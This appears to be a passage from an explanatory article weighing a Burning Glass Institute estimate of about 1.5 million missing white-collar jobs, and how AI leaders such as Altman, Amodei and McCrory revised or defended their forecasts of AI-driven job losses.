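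*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), an Axios story of November 23, covers a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers argue that AI's effect may appear as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. They write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

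They extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, so 1.5 million jobs are missing. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so only that many of the missing jobs ever existed. The other 800,000 are jobs the economy would have added if the trend had continued.

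The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed trend. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* uses a similar group of industries: finance, information, and professional and business services. These added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade before April 2023. Compared with that pace continuing until October 2026, the shortfall is about 2.8 million jobs. If companies had overhired so much by April 2023 that no further growth was due, it is 700,000. Irwin and Brown note the researchers' caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. No version of the calculation can show how much of it is due to AI.

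The total also depends on how white-collar jobs are defined. The Axios story on white-collar jobs counts by industry, so its total of 31.9 million includes a bank's security guards and leaves out a hospital's accountants. That is less than half the number of Americans in white-collar occupations, even when sales jobs are excluded from those occupations.

If all 1.5 million missing workers were unemployed, they would add about 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate. The rate is 4%, so if the gap is real, most of them must be doing something else. For example, a graduate who wanted to be an analyst may be working in a restaurant or have gone back to university.

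Low unemployment has hidden an industry's decline before. The United States lost 3 million manufacturing jobs, or 18%, between 2000 and 2006, but unemployment averaged 4.6% in 2006. Most of those jobs never came back. Axios also warned that white-collar employment had been falling while the economy grew strongly, which is unusual, and that a recession could make the losses far worse.

According to the Burning Glass report, in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. If 20% of an industry's postings were normally entry-level, an 8% fall would bring that to 18.4%. The share moved in the direction Amodei predicted, but it fell by far less than half.

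### How the forecasters responded

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the clearest retraction. In May 2026 he said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong about this", Axios reported. His concession was about timing, but he also said a jobs apocalypse was unlikely.

The share of chief executives who expected AI to reduce their headcount had already fallen from about 46% in January 2025 to 24% that December, according to a survey by the consulting firm EY-Parthenon cited by Tech Brew. Farley's company, Ford, said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short, according to Bussewitz. This shows that Ford misjudged what AI could do in its own business, but it doesn't disprove Farley's forecast about office workers, which had no deadline.

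Amodei changed his emphasis more than once, according to Lichtenberg. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low wages. In May he sounded much more hopeful. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that total consumption of something can rise when it becomes cheaper.

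With AI doing 90% of the work, every job would survive only if customers wanted ten times as much of it. Beginners would benefit least, because the remaining 10% is likely to be the part that takes experience.

By June Amodei was alarmed again. He argued that significant, lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for a universal basic income and for wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. He still maintains that AI may permanently eliminate a great deal of work, though in May he described a way in which it might not.

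His head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees about the near future. In a July 2026 essay, McCrory wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market so far. Unemployment was no worse among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. He attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database, and people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes.

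However, McCrory's comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because the government classifies unemployed people by their last one. If AI mainly stops people from getting a first job, unemployment rates by occupation would miss many of those affected. McCrory did acknowledge that hiring of young people had softened in highly exposed roles, as Stanford found.

He also predicted that unemployment would not be noticeably higher a year later, in July 2027, "at least not because of AI." Amodei's period of one to five years runs to May 2030, so both men could be right.
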